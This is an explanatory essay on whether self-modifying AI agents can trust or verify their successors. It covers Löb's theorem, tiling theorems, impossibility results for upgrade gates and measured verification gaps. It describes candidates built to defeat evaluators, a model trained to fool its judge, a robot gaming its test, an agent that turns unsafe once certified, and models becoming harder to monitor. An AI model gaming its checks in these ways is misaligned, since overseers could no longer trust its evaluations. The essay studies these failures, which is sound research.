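An agent can't get around Löb's argument by reasoning about what it knows instead of what it can prove. Standard logics of knowledge give knowing the same properties of proof that the argument needs, and they also assume that whatever an agent knows is true. If such a logic can express self-referential sentences, every statement becomes provable in it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way, and that most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of them. It proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency, though any replacement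 that keeps self-reference has to weaken at least one assumption that looks harmless.

### Trust with probabilities

An agent that reasons with probabilities can judge its own reasoning 99 per cent likely to be sound and act on that, without needing a proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

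In the same year Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked out how a system could assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. For any sentence φ and any numbers *a* and *b*, it satisfies the rule

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(φ) < *b*) = 1.

If the system gives φ a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability is between 0.699 and 0.701. It can't always be certain that the figure is exactly 0.7, and this tiny uncertainty prevents the paradoxes. But no computer could run the system in full. According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, many of the old obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics, and Fallenstein found a version of the procrastination paradox there.

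Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A computer could run it, although very slowly. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where simple programs bet on the statements. The method adjusts the prices so that no efficient program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

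In the long run, a reasoner of this type obeys an approximate version of van Fraassen's reflection principle. It trusts the conclusions it will reach after more thought without knowing what they will be, as Vingean reflection requires.

However, the guarantee doesn't apply by any particular date, and Demski and colleagues point out that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The reasoner also trusts only the same method running for longer. An agent that upgrades its reasoning would need to trust a changed method, and the theorem gives it no reason to.

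### Tiling theorems for updateless agents

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting its later self if, given the opportunity, it doesn't prefer to modify that self. Trust depends on which modifications are available, since an agent might be happy with its successor's memory but want to change the successor's arithmetic. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time, even when it could.

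They study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. Such an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After heads, paying is a pure loss, and the two most popular decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that follows either theory therefore has a reason to modify itself before the toss so that it will pay, whereas a UDT agent would pay without the modification.

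There are two versions of the theory. UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u* | I do *a* when I observe *o*],

where the expectation uses the agent's beliefs from before the observation.

Demski and colleagues' first theorem is that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The theorem assumes fairness, which means that utility depends only on how a policy makes the agent behave, not on how the agent thinks. For example, a robot that plans to rewire itself with a soldering iron so that it will turn left at the next junction could instead pretend to use the iron and then choose to turn left. Both plans produce the same outward behaviour, so under the fairness assumption they have the same expected utility. The same reasoning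 applies to any self-modifying policy. Demski and colleagues don't find the result very satisfying, because an agent that settles all its choices in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

A UDT 1.0 agent does make its choices separately, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and can't remember its first choice when it makes the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

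The second theorem therefore adds a coordination assumption. If some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then in every situation the agent must judge that policy's action to be at least as good as its own. Under this assumption and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. But the result depends almost entirely on the coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues complain that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, not because of how it makes them.

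Their third theorem is an attempt to improve on this. The agent knows that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, but not which actions it will choose. The theorem allows only self-modifications that change the response to a single observation and don't trigger further modifications. It also requires Faith in Joint Argmax, the assumption that the agent values "whatever I will judge to be the best action" at least as highly as it values the action that is in fact best by its own estimates. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and describe it as almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

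All three theorems leave out competence risk. Demski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their formalism makes every self-modification "absolutely sure to work", so the botched upgrade in the earlier expected-utility example could never happen. The formalism also leaves out most of the reasons to upgrade. A UDT agent finds the best action by its own standards without spending any time or effort, so it can't gain from thinking faster or better. It therefore declines to modify itself without ever having to weigh a likely gain against a possible loss. Adding a chance of failure would probably make self-modification even less attractive to this agent, but it wouldn't show what a less perfect agent should do.

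A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, deals with part of the problem. It allows the agent to misjudge the value of its later choice by a small amount ε, and proves that the agent will prefer a self-modification by at most ε if the other assumptions hold. For an agent that learns over many rounds, the paper also proves that the average error shrinks towards zero under further conditions, such as a form of independence between the agent's choices in different situations, or an obligation to keep exploring.

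A low average error doesn't rule out rare, serious mistakes. If the agent made a serious error only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its average error would approach zero, but any one of those errors might lead to a permanent and harmful change. Demski and colleagues recognise the related problem that an agent can't learn from experience how good a permanent self-modification is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

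### Agents that do not act on proofs

Current AI systems don't generally act on proofs about themselves, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't stop them from upgrading. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* argues that the obstacle is still worth studying, because people use formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software, and an agent about to make a dangerous change to itself might do the same. A natural argument for the agent would be that its successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound too. An agent that reasons with probabilities can use this argument without contradiction, but it can't become more confident in the successor than it was in itself.

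Soundness is also only part of competence. A sound successor never proves anything false from true axioms, but it might be slow, fail to find the proofs it needs or lose its ability to read French. If the hospital agent's axioms understate how often demand surges, a sound successor will prove that an order is safe when it is too small. A complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not remove any of these risks.

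More modest proofs may be useful to a self-modifying system. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) proposes letting a program change itself as long as each change comes with a proof that satisfies a fixed checker. Only the small checker needs to be trustworthy, so a language model can propose both the change and the proof. Amin demonstrates this on an interpreter, a program that runs code. One change makes the interpreter treat a number at the start of an expression as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24. The proof shows that existing programs behave as before, so (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result. The rules for accepting changes can also change, subject to a check one level up.

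This method prevents unintended damage without requiring proof that a change is an improvement. The interpreter doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound, because the checker is separate from it. But the method depends on an exact definition of what the interpreter should do, and nobody has a comparable definition of what it means for a neural network to be as good at French as before.

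*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that self-improving language models give up exact self-verification. The system would instead rely on approximate trust, based on how its successor behaves in a simulation of limited length. It would not have to prove itself sound, but it would miss any fault that appeared only after the simulation ended, such as a memory that slowly fills with mistaken lessons.

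## Can an automatic test tell an improvement from a defect?

Today's self-modifying systems generally test a proposed upgrade instead of proving that it will help. The test might be a set of problems with known answers, a second model that reviews the change, or a learned scoring function. *The Self-Improvement Problem* examines how reliable such a test can be in principle if it runs without human help and always reaches a decision.

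The paper treats an agent, including its weights, scaffold and memory, as a computer program. The gate is another program that reads the current agent and a candidate, then accepts or rejects the candidate after a finite time. The candidate is an improvement if its true score is higher than the current agent's. The true score depends only on what a program does, not on how it is written, and may be impossible to compute.

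A gate is sound if it accepts only improvements, and complete if it accepts every improvement. The paper's first theorem is that no gate can be both sound and complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete.

### A candidate that defeats the gate

The proof uses a very simple true score. A program scores 1 if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. Suppose the current agent outputs 0, so its score is 0. Now consider a candidate that works as follows:

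1. It runs the gate on the current agent and on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The gate always finishes, so it must either accept or reject this candidate. If the gate accepts it, the candidate scores 0, which is no better than the current agent, so the gate isn't sound. If the gate rejects it, the candidate scores 1, which is an improvement, so the gate isn't complete. The candidate needs its own code for the first step, but Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computation, guarantees that such a program exists.

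The argument works for any true score that depends only on a program's behaviour and ranks some possible program above another. For example, suppose the hospital agent currently orders too few drugs. A candidate could run the gate on itself, then order too few drugs if the gate accepts it and enough if the gate rejects it.

If a designer rejected every candidate that runs the gate, this candidate would then behave well, so the gate would have missed an improvement. That would matter little if only such contrived programs caused trouble, but much more ordinary ones do too.

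### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, which ones have a given property of behaviour, unless every program has the property or none does. Properties of a program's text can be much easier to check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Whether a candidate outperforms the current agent is a question about behaviour, so Rice's theorem rules out a perfect gate.

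The reason is that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will finish. This is known as the halting problem. Let X be any program, and let the candidate run X, ignore the result and then output 1. The candidate scores 1 if X finishes and 0 if X runs forever. A perfect gate would accept the candidate exactly when X finishes, and would therefore solve the halting problem. This candidate doesn't contain the gate or refer to itself.

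Agents that use software tools can be in the same position. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that calls a harmless tool and runs a dangerous program only if the tool finishes. Predicting whether this agent is safe can be as hard as the halting problem, no matter how simple the agent is.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* acknowledges that its first theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Its proof adds an explicit candidate that uses the gate's decision against it. This is an extreme form of reward hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy its evaluator without doing the task well.

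Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Even if a system is known to have a safety property now, no general method can determine whether it will keep that property after its next change. The same argument applies to competence, if competence is a property of behaviour, so a certificate for one version doesn't automatically cover the next.

### Searching, chance and secrecy

An agent can make progress by finding one good upgrade, without judging every possible one. The paper's second theorem therefore considers a searcher, which reads the current agent and the code that generates proposals. The searcher must return a real improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, but it can skip difficult candidates as long as it finds another that works.

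The proof uses a list with only one candidate that could be an improvement. Every other entry is a copy of the current agent, which scores 0. The one candidate runs the searcher on this same list, then outputs 0 if the searcher chooses it and 1 otherwise. If the searcher chooses this candidate, the candidate isn't an improvement. If the searcher returns a copy of the current agent or nothing, it has missed the only improvement available.

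Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, so that a candidate can't predict its decision with certainty, and gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 in every case. Because the gate always finishes, it can use only finitely many sequences of coin flips on a given pair of programs. An ordinary program could try them all and give the more probable answer. That program would be a perfect gate without any randomness, which is impossible.

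A gate with a memory might change its decisions over time, but at any moment it is an ordinary gate with fixed memory contents, so it fails on some candidate. Using several reviewing programs doesn't help either, because a single program can simulate them all.

Keeping the gate's code secret is more useful in practice. A system that can't read the code can't deliberately write the candidate that defeats the gate, although that candidate still exists. But the system gets some information about the gate from each decision, and may learn to predict what the gate will accept.

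Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, shows how much damage training on a judge's verdicts can do. A small language model answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained it to produce answers that the judge accepted, and kept its accuracy low by preventing it from writing out its reasoning. The judge's acceptance rate rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20 per cent. Judges from other model families, which had no part in the training, also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel that accepted an answer only when three judges agreed still passed 55 per cent of the wrong answers.

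Zhou also found that when the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one under review, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 71.9 per cent. This remedy works only if the judge can usually solve the problem itself, because its error rate limits how reliable its verdicts can be.

### What time limits restore

*The Self-Improvement Problem* also proves that a perfect search is possible if the gate sets limits in advance. The gate considers a fixed number of proposals, limits the time to generate each one, and runs each for at most *T* steps. It can then try them all and return the first that scores higher than the current agent within the time limit. The proof checker Lean has verified this theorem and the two impossibility theorems.

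The candidate that defeated the unlimited gate fails here because it has to run the gate as part of its own work. The gate may spend *T* steps on each proposal, so running it takes more than *T* steps, and the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

But the guarantee applies only to the proxy score, which measures what a program does within the limit. That may be enough if late answers are useless, but the gate may also discard a late answer that is still valuable or miss a late action that is harmful. Franco and Gershenson describe a "slow copy" of a dangerous program, which wastes time before doing what the original does. A check that compares the two only within a time limit won't detect that the copy is dangerous.

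Limits can also leave a problem solvable in theory but impractical to solve. If an agent has limited memory and its tools have time limits, a checker can in principle follow the agent until it stops or starts repeating itself. Franco and Gershenson prove that this problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. All known methods can take impractically long in the worst case. A gate that stops after *T* steps avoids this delay, but it does not check what the agent does later.

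### How the test score can rise while ability falls

A series of upgrades can steadily make an agent worse even if every decision is correct by the proxy score. Suppose the agent has ten tasks, and the gate counts how many it solves before a time limit. The original agent solves all ten but is slightly too slow on every one, so its proxy score is 0 and its true score is 10.

Each upgrade makes the agent fast enough at one task and makes it fail another. The gate accepts every upgrade because the proxy score rises by one each time:

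| Upgrades accepted | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After five upgrades the agent has lost half its abilities, even though no candidate tried to deceive the gate and every gate decision was correct by the measure it used.

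*The Self-Improvement Problem* proposes keeping the short time limit for routine decisions but occasionally retesting with a longer one. With enough time, the original agent scores 10 and the latest version scores 5, which makes the loss obvious. This works only if the longer limit leaves room for the slow answers and someone has kept the original agent or its results for comparison. It is an open question how fast the true score can fall if the system that proposes upgrades adapts to the schedule of longer tests.

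Gumbau Mezquita proves a more general result about checks with limited tests, time or information. If such a check never rejects correct evidence, there is a sequence of versions that it approves at every stage even though the property it checks for keeps failing.

Experiments show similar gaps between proxy and true scores. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems. In 24 of them, gains on the tests that guided development carried over only partly, or not at all, to a separate evaluation. The problem may be more common, because most of the studies didn't report both scores in a way that would reveal it.

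Chen and colleagues describe a robotics study in which the system accepted changes only after they passed several tests, including a task held back from development. Yet the system never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The test for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface.

Luck can also produce apparent progress. Suppose a system tries 25 changes that make no difference and accepts each one that scores higher than the current version. If the scores vary randomly and independently, the first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the original, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Chen and colleagues calculate that the system will accept about 2.9 useless changes on average. Statistical acceptance tests, such as the one in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), can limit these errors,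 but they can't correct a test that measures the wrong thing.

### Gates that accept only proofs

A designer who can't have both guarantees might choose soundness. The gate could accept an upgrade only if it comes with a proof that the true score will rise, as the Gödel machine does. It would always finish, because checking a given proof takes finite time. If the proof system is sound, the gate would never accept a defect, but it would miss infinitely many real improvements.

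The reason is that a program could list everything such a gate would ever accept, by generating all possible proofs in turn and keeping the valid ones, but no program can list all the real improvements. Confirming that a candidate improves on an agent that scores 0 requires confirming that the agent does score 0. If it scores 0 because it runs forever, watching it can't establish that it won't finish later. And if the gate missed only a finite number of improvements, a programmer could add them to the program's list by hand, making the list complete, which is impossible.

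Franco and Gershenson construct an example in which a safety certifier that never approves an unsafe agent also never approves a harmless one. The agent repeatedly does something harmless while checking whether the certifier has approved it, and would do something dangerous if it found that it had been approved. Approval would make the agent unsafe, so the certifier never approves it, and the agent remains harmless forever.

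Rejecting infinitely many improvements may not matter much, since the gate might still accept infinitely many others. An agent is unlikely to be worse off without an upgrade like this one. The lack of usable proofs for neural networks, which also limits the Gödel machine, is a greater practical problem.

A gate can also require only proof that a change does no harm, as Amin's checker does. *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tests such a gate on a small network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. The gate starts from a safe version of the network, calculates how far the weights can move before the robot might hit something, and accepts any change within that distance. In one trial it accepted all 500 changes, and none was unsafe. Another experiment searched for better weights within the permitted distance and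 improved performance by about 3 per cent. However, the changes in the first trial were about 30 times smaller than those Scrivens normally used to vary the network. The calculation also depends on how sensitive the robot's path is to the network's weights. Scrivens could prove a limit on this sensitivity for small networks, but had to estimate it for a large language model.

### How much the worst case matters

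The impossibility theorems show that every automatic gate fails on some candidate, but not that it fails often. *The Self-Improvement Problem* says the theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates for restricted purposes. A gate that failed only on programs nobody would propose would be good enough for most uses. Even the judge in the earlier calculation, which approved 20 per cent of bad upgrades, raised confidence in an upgrade from 70 to 91 per cent.

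This is a good reason not to treat the theorems as a forecast. But Zhou's experiment and the ten-task example show that gates can fail without any specially constructed program. Long series of upgrades are also difficult for statistical reasons. In a companion paper, *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), Scrivens analyses gates that classify upgrades by measured features when those of good and bad upgrades overlap. If the average measurements of the two groups differ by one standard deviation, a gate strict enough to accept only one in a million bad upgrades would accept only about 87 in a million good ones. In Scrivens's simulated control tasks the difference was less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which would make the trade-off even worse. But an agent that makes only ten upgrades could use a much less strict gate, and better measurements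 might separate good upgrades from bad ones better.

Another response is to restrict what an agent can become. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems only from operations proved to preserve the desired property, and requiring that the systems always halt. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system doesn't guarantee the property for every system it might later become. The objection is decisive if the agent can rewrite itself freely, but weaker if every successor must also consist of approved operations, because the guarantee then comes from how the successor is built. However, this restriction also rules out any upgrade that needs another operation, however good the upgrade is.

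The theorems cover only automatic procedures, so they also don't apply to a gate that consults a person. *The Self-Improvement Problem* treats this as a reason to base some decisions on evidence from outside the loop. *R² Flow* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a loop without human review must at least judge updates by something other than the reward it trains on. In one of the paper's comparisons, which Chen and colleagues discuss, most of the changes accepted using the training reward raised that reward but lowered the separately verified score.

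People are imperfect judges too, even though the theorems don't cover them. They can't be expected to solve the halting problem for arbitrary programs, and Zhou cites evidence that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead its raters. But a person can notice that the test itself is wrong, for example when a robot passes every trial without ever completing its task. In the robot study, people repaired the software around the robot about twice for every change the system accepted. They could do this because they understood what the robot was supposed to do and could see that it hadn't done it. They may not be able to do the same for a successor whose work they can't follow.

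## Does the ability to check oneself grow as fast as the thing to be checked?

If people can't follow a successor's work, the agent will have to do much of the checking itself. One view is that this should go well because checking is easier than producing, so as an agent gets smarter, it also gets better at judging its own upgrades. The opposing view is that a larger system has more to check, and that whatever causes an agent's mistakes often also keeps it from noticing them.

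Simple arithmetic supports the first view. Finding the factors of 8,051 may take dozens of trial divisions, but checking that 83 and 97 are the factors takes only one multiplication. For an eight-digit number, the search can take more than a thousand divisions, even using only primes, while the check is still one multiplication.

An upgrade is harder to check, because the agent needs to know that the change hasn't damaged anything. One failed task would disprove this, but no comparably short piece of evidence would prove it. The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the system. Ten components form 45 pairs that might interfere with each other, and 100 components form 4,950, so a checker that became ten times faster while the system became ten times larger would fall behind. The agent can also repeat its own errors when it checks its work. If the hospital agent wrongly believes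 that two drugs are interchangeable, it will order the wrong one and then approve the order on review.

### Measuring the gap

Researchers call the difference between a model's ability to produce correct answers and its ability to recognise them the generation-verification gap. One way to measure it is to have a model answer a set of questions, judge its own answers and discard those it rejects. The gap is the resulting rise in accuracy. If a share *g* of the answers is correct, and the model accepts a share *a* of the correct answers and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the gap is

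*g*(1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*).

Suppose half the answers are correct, and the model accepts 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. Accuracy then rises from 50 to 67 per cent. If 90 per cent of the answers are correct and the acceptance rates stay the same, accuracy rises only from 90 to 95 per cent. The gain from checking can therefore shrink because the answers have improved, even if the model checks them just as well. An agent deciding whether to accept upgrades should track *b*, the share of its own mistakes that it accepts. Checking does not improve accuracy when *b* equals *a*, the share of correct answers that it accepts.

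How much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them varies with the type of question. A model that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't work out the date, so it has little to check a guess against. In 2024, Song and colleagues tested one model on factual questions and found no gap between the two abilities. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports a robust gap in experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the facts during training. The gap disappeared for facts that appeared very often in training. The paper also discusses work by West and colleagues on other tasks, where models were better at producing than at checking.

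Self-improvement can also use up the gap. If a model trains on its own answers that it approves, it eventually produces mostly answers it would approve, and further rounds teach it little. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, cite evidence that fixed self-improvement loops become less effective as a model's ability to solve tasks outpaces its ability to evaluate its solutions. They argue that agents should learn to plan and evaluate their own learning instead of following a human-designed loop. One of their examples is Voyager, a Minecraft agent that tracks its skills and chooses what to learn next. It did better than agents following a curriculum written by experts. But choosing what to learn next in Minecraft is easier than choosing how to evaluate oneself, because an agent with poor judgement might choose a poor evaluation and never discover the mistake.

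### Correcting their own work

Early studies of self-correction were discouraging. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models without outside feedback couldn't correct their own reasoning and often did worse after revising it. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own output, stopped producing improvements after a few rounds.

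Models have become far more capable since then, and many now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write trick questions of a type that psychologists use. The task had clear rules but no single correct answer. In the best-known example of such a question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models wrote needed a tempting wrong answer and one correct answer, and it couldn't copy a published test item. When a question failed, the model explained why, wrote itself advice and tried again.

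The share of valid questions rose from 23 to 44 per cent, but the scoring kept every question that had passed the first time, so the share couldn't fall. It would have reached about 41 per cent if each replacement had had the same 23 per cent chance of being valid. In about 85 per cent of failed revisions, the model repeated the type of fault it had just tried to correct. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others. One weakness of the study is that language models graded the questions, and their grades agreed only moderately with those of human raters.

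More recent work trains models to check their own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model trained to solve problems in areas such as mathematics gave better answers, but its ability to judge them didn't improve as much. A model trained only to judge its own solutions became better at both judging and solving. This is evidence that good checking doesn't come automatically with greater ability. It is also encouraging, because developers can train the skill deliberately.

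However, this kind of training works best when someone knows the correct answers. *Variation in Verification* (2025) studies checking as an ability in its own right, but it too covers only problems with objectively correct answers. An agent deciding whether a new way of reasoning is better than its old one has no answer key. Zhou's remedy of making a judge solve each problem first doesn't help much either, because it gives up the supposed advantage of checking an answer over producing one.

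### Proofs that a small program can check

The best evidence that checking can keep up comes from formal proofs. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models are well suited to writing proofs because it doesn't matter if they write nonsense. The proof checker rejects any invalid proof, and the model has to try again. The checker is a small program that doesn't need to become more intelligent as proofs get longer or the prover gets smarter.

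Models have improved very quickly at writing computer-checked proofs. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude could complete many complex proof steps but still needed a human "project manager". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presents the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem, which Claude wrote largely on its own in 11 days. The proof contains 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's original proof was 129 pages and took people months to verify.

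The same approach works on ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs huge numbers of varied inputs. Such testing covers only the inputs it tries, whereas a proof can cover every input up to a given size. The 180 million lines of proof are more than anyone could read, but people don't need to read them.

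A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs, run on a mathematical model of the computer with inputs smaller than 64 MB. The proofs show that each program will finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory, but not that its output is correct. For example, a library that displayed every photograph upside down could satisfy the same proof.

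A person can also write the wrong theorem statement. *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, by the software company Succinct, describes how a mistake in the definitions that the proofs relied on weakened one of the theorems. Claude happened to prove the stronger version, but the checker would have accepted the weaker one. Succinct recommends that people write such definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

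Amin's checker accepts a change to an interpreter only with a proof that existing programs will behave as before. She thinks such tools make self-modifying programs worth reconsidering. Researchers built many of these programs in the 1980s. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, for example, used rules of thumb to invent new ones, but nobody could reason reliably about what it would become. Amin blames the lack of practical checking rather than self-modification itself. Proofs also suit a long series of upgrades better than tests do. Tests leave a small risk with each upgrade, and these risks add up, but if every change provably preserves existing behaviour, so does the whole series.

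Proofs are hard to apply to a network's weights because the weights have no specification. Nobody can define good medical advice exactly, for example, which is why developers train networks on examples. Claude could prove that the program running a network multiplies its numbers correctly, and the network could still give worse medical advice than before. A self-modifying agent could use proofs to protect its scaffold and the code of its gate, but its judgement lies mostly in its weights.

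### Judging ideas before testing them

When no proof is available, an agent has to choose which upgrades are worth trying, and the consequences of a wrong choice can be serious. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (Cao and Yang, 2026) gives two reasons why this choice is difficult. Sometimes the standard of success is clear but the result takes years to arrive, as with a new drug. In other cases, a new idea has value that the existing standard can't measure. Negative numbers, for instance, gave meaning to calculations that mathematicians had not allowed before, so an agent that judged them by the old rules would have rejected them.

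Cao and Yang measure part of a new concept's value by how much it shortens solutions. The concept is worth adding if its definition is shorter than the total length it saves across a family of problems. For example, a concept that takes 100 symbols to define and saves 5 symbols per problem gives a net saving only after 20 problems. An agent that knows of only 10 such problems will reject the concept, and will be right to do so given what it knows. Some of the problems that would justify the concept may be impossible to express without it.

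*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

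Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at general agentic tasks. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence that it judges better than chance.

These results suggest that judgement lags well behind other abilities, but the test has limits. Its labels record what researchers preferred, and no one carried out the proposals to see which worked. The researchers agreed only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed their scores and the benchmark's designers selected the clearest cases. A reader commenting on the online version of *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 reached 69 per cent on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered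 the same question, models may have paid too much attention to how closely each one answered it.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed a larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals from papers submitted to a leading conference. They compared models' judgements of the methods with the conference reviewers' scores and found that current models are persistently too optimistic. An agent choosing its own upgrades with this bias would accept a larger share of the bad ones.

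A checker can sometimes make up for weak judgement by reading how a model reached its answer. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that this is becoming less reliable as models' visible reasoning reveals less.

### What models can report about themselves

An agent might also check an upgrade by examining its own workings. Zhang and colleagues review experiments on whether language models can do this and report mixed results. Larger models are better at predicting which of their answers are correct. Ferrando and colleagues found patterns inside models that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and altering these patterns changed how often the models made things up. In a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, models trained to have new habits, such as taking risks, could describe those habits accurately. A successor with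 this ability might be able to report some of the ways an upgrade had changed it.

It is less clear that a model knows anything about itself that an outsider couldn't learn. Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song and colleagues compared 21 models and found that they reported their own grammar judgements no more accurately than similar models predicted them. Other researchers found that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity, and that reflection sometimes strengthens a mistaken belief. If a model has no special access to itself, an unmodified copy could assess the successor about as well as the successor could assess itself, without sharing any damage from the upgrade.

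### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a critical level of self-knowledge, the introspection threshold, below which self-improvement stalls or accumulates errors, and at or above which an agent could keep improving without human help. They modelled the idea on von Neumann's threshold for machines that build other machines. They think current language models probably fall below the introspection threshold.

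In their formal model, a program *e* reads a complete description of itself and simulates its own behaviour for up to *T* steps. An evaluator *V* assesses the simulation, and a modifier *M* then writes the successor:

*e*′ = *M*(*V*(*f*<sub>*T*</sub>(*e*))),

where *f*<sub>*T*</sub> is the simulation. They prove that a program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. They also prove a converse. A finite program that can make any edit it chooses to its own code, and gets no outside copy of that code, must contain a full description of itself. To change one part and leave the others exactly as they were, it has to be able to reproduce the others.

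These theorems are about an agent's power to change itself, which is different from the power to improve. The proof of the first uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that tries every possible string of symbols until it reaches the required program. An agent that did this could become a highly capable program or one that does nothing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee better performance, and that no evaluator can recognise every improvement. These limits leave little support for the claim that self-improvement becomes sustainable at the threshold.

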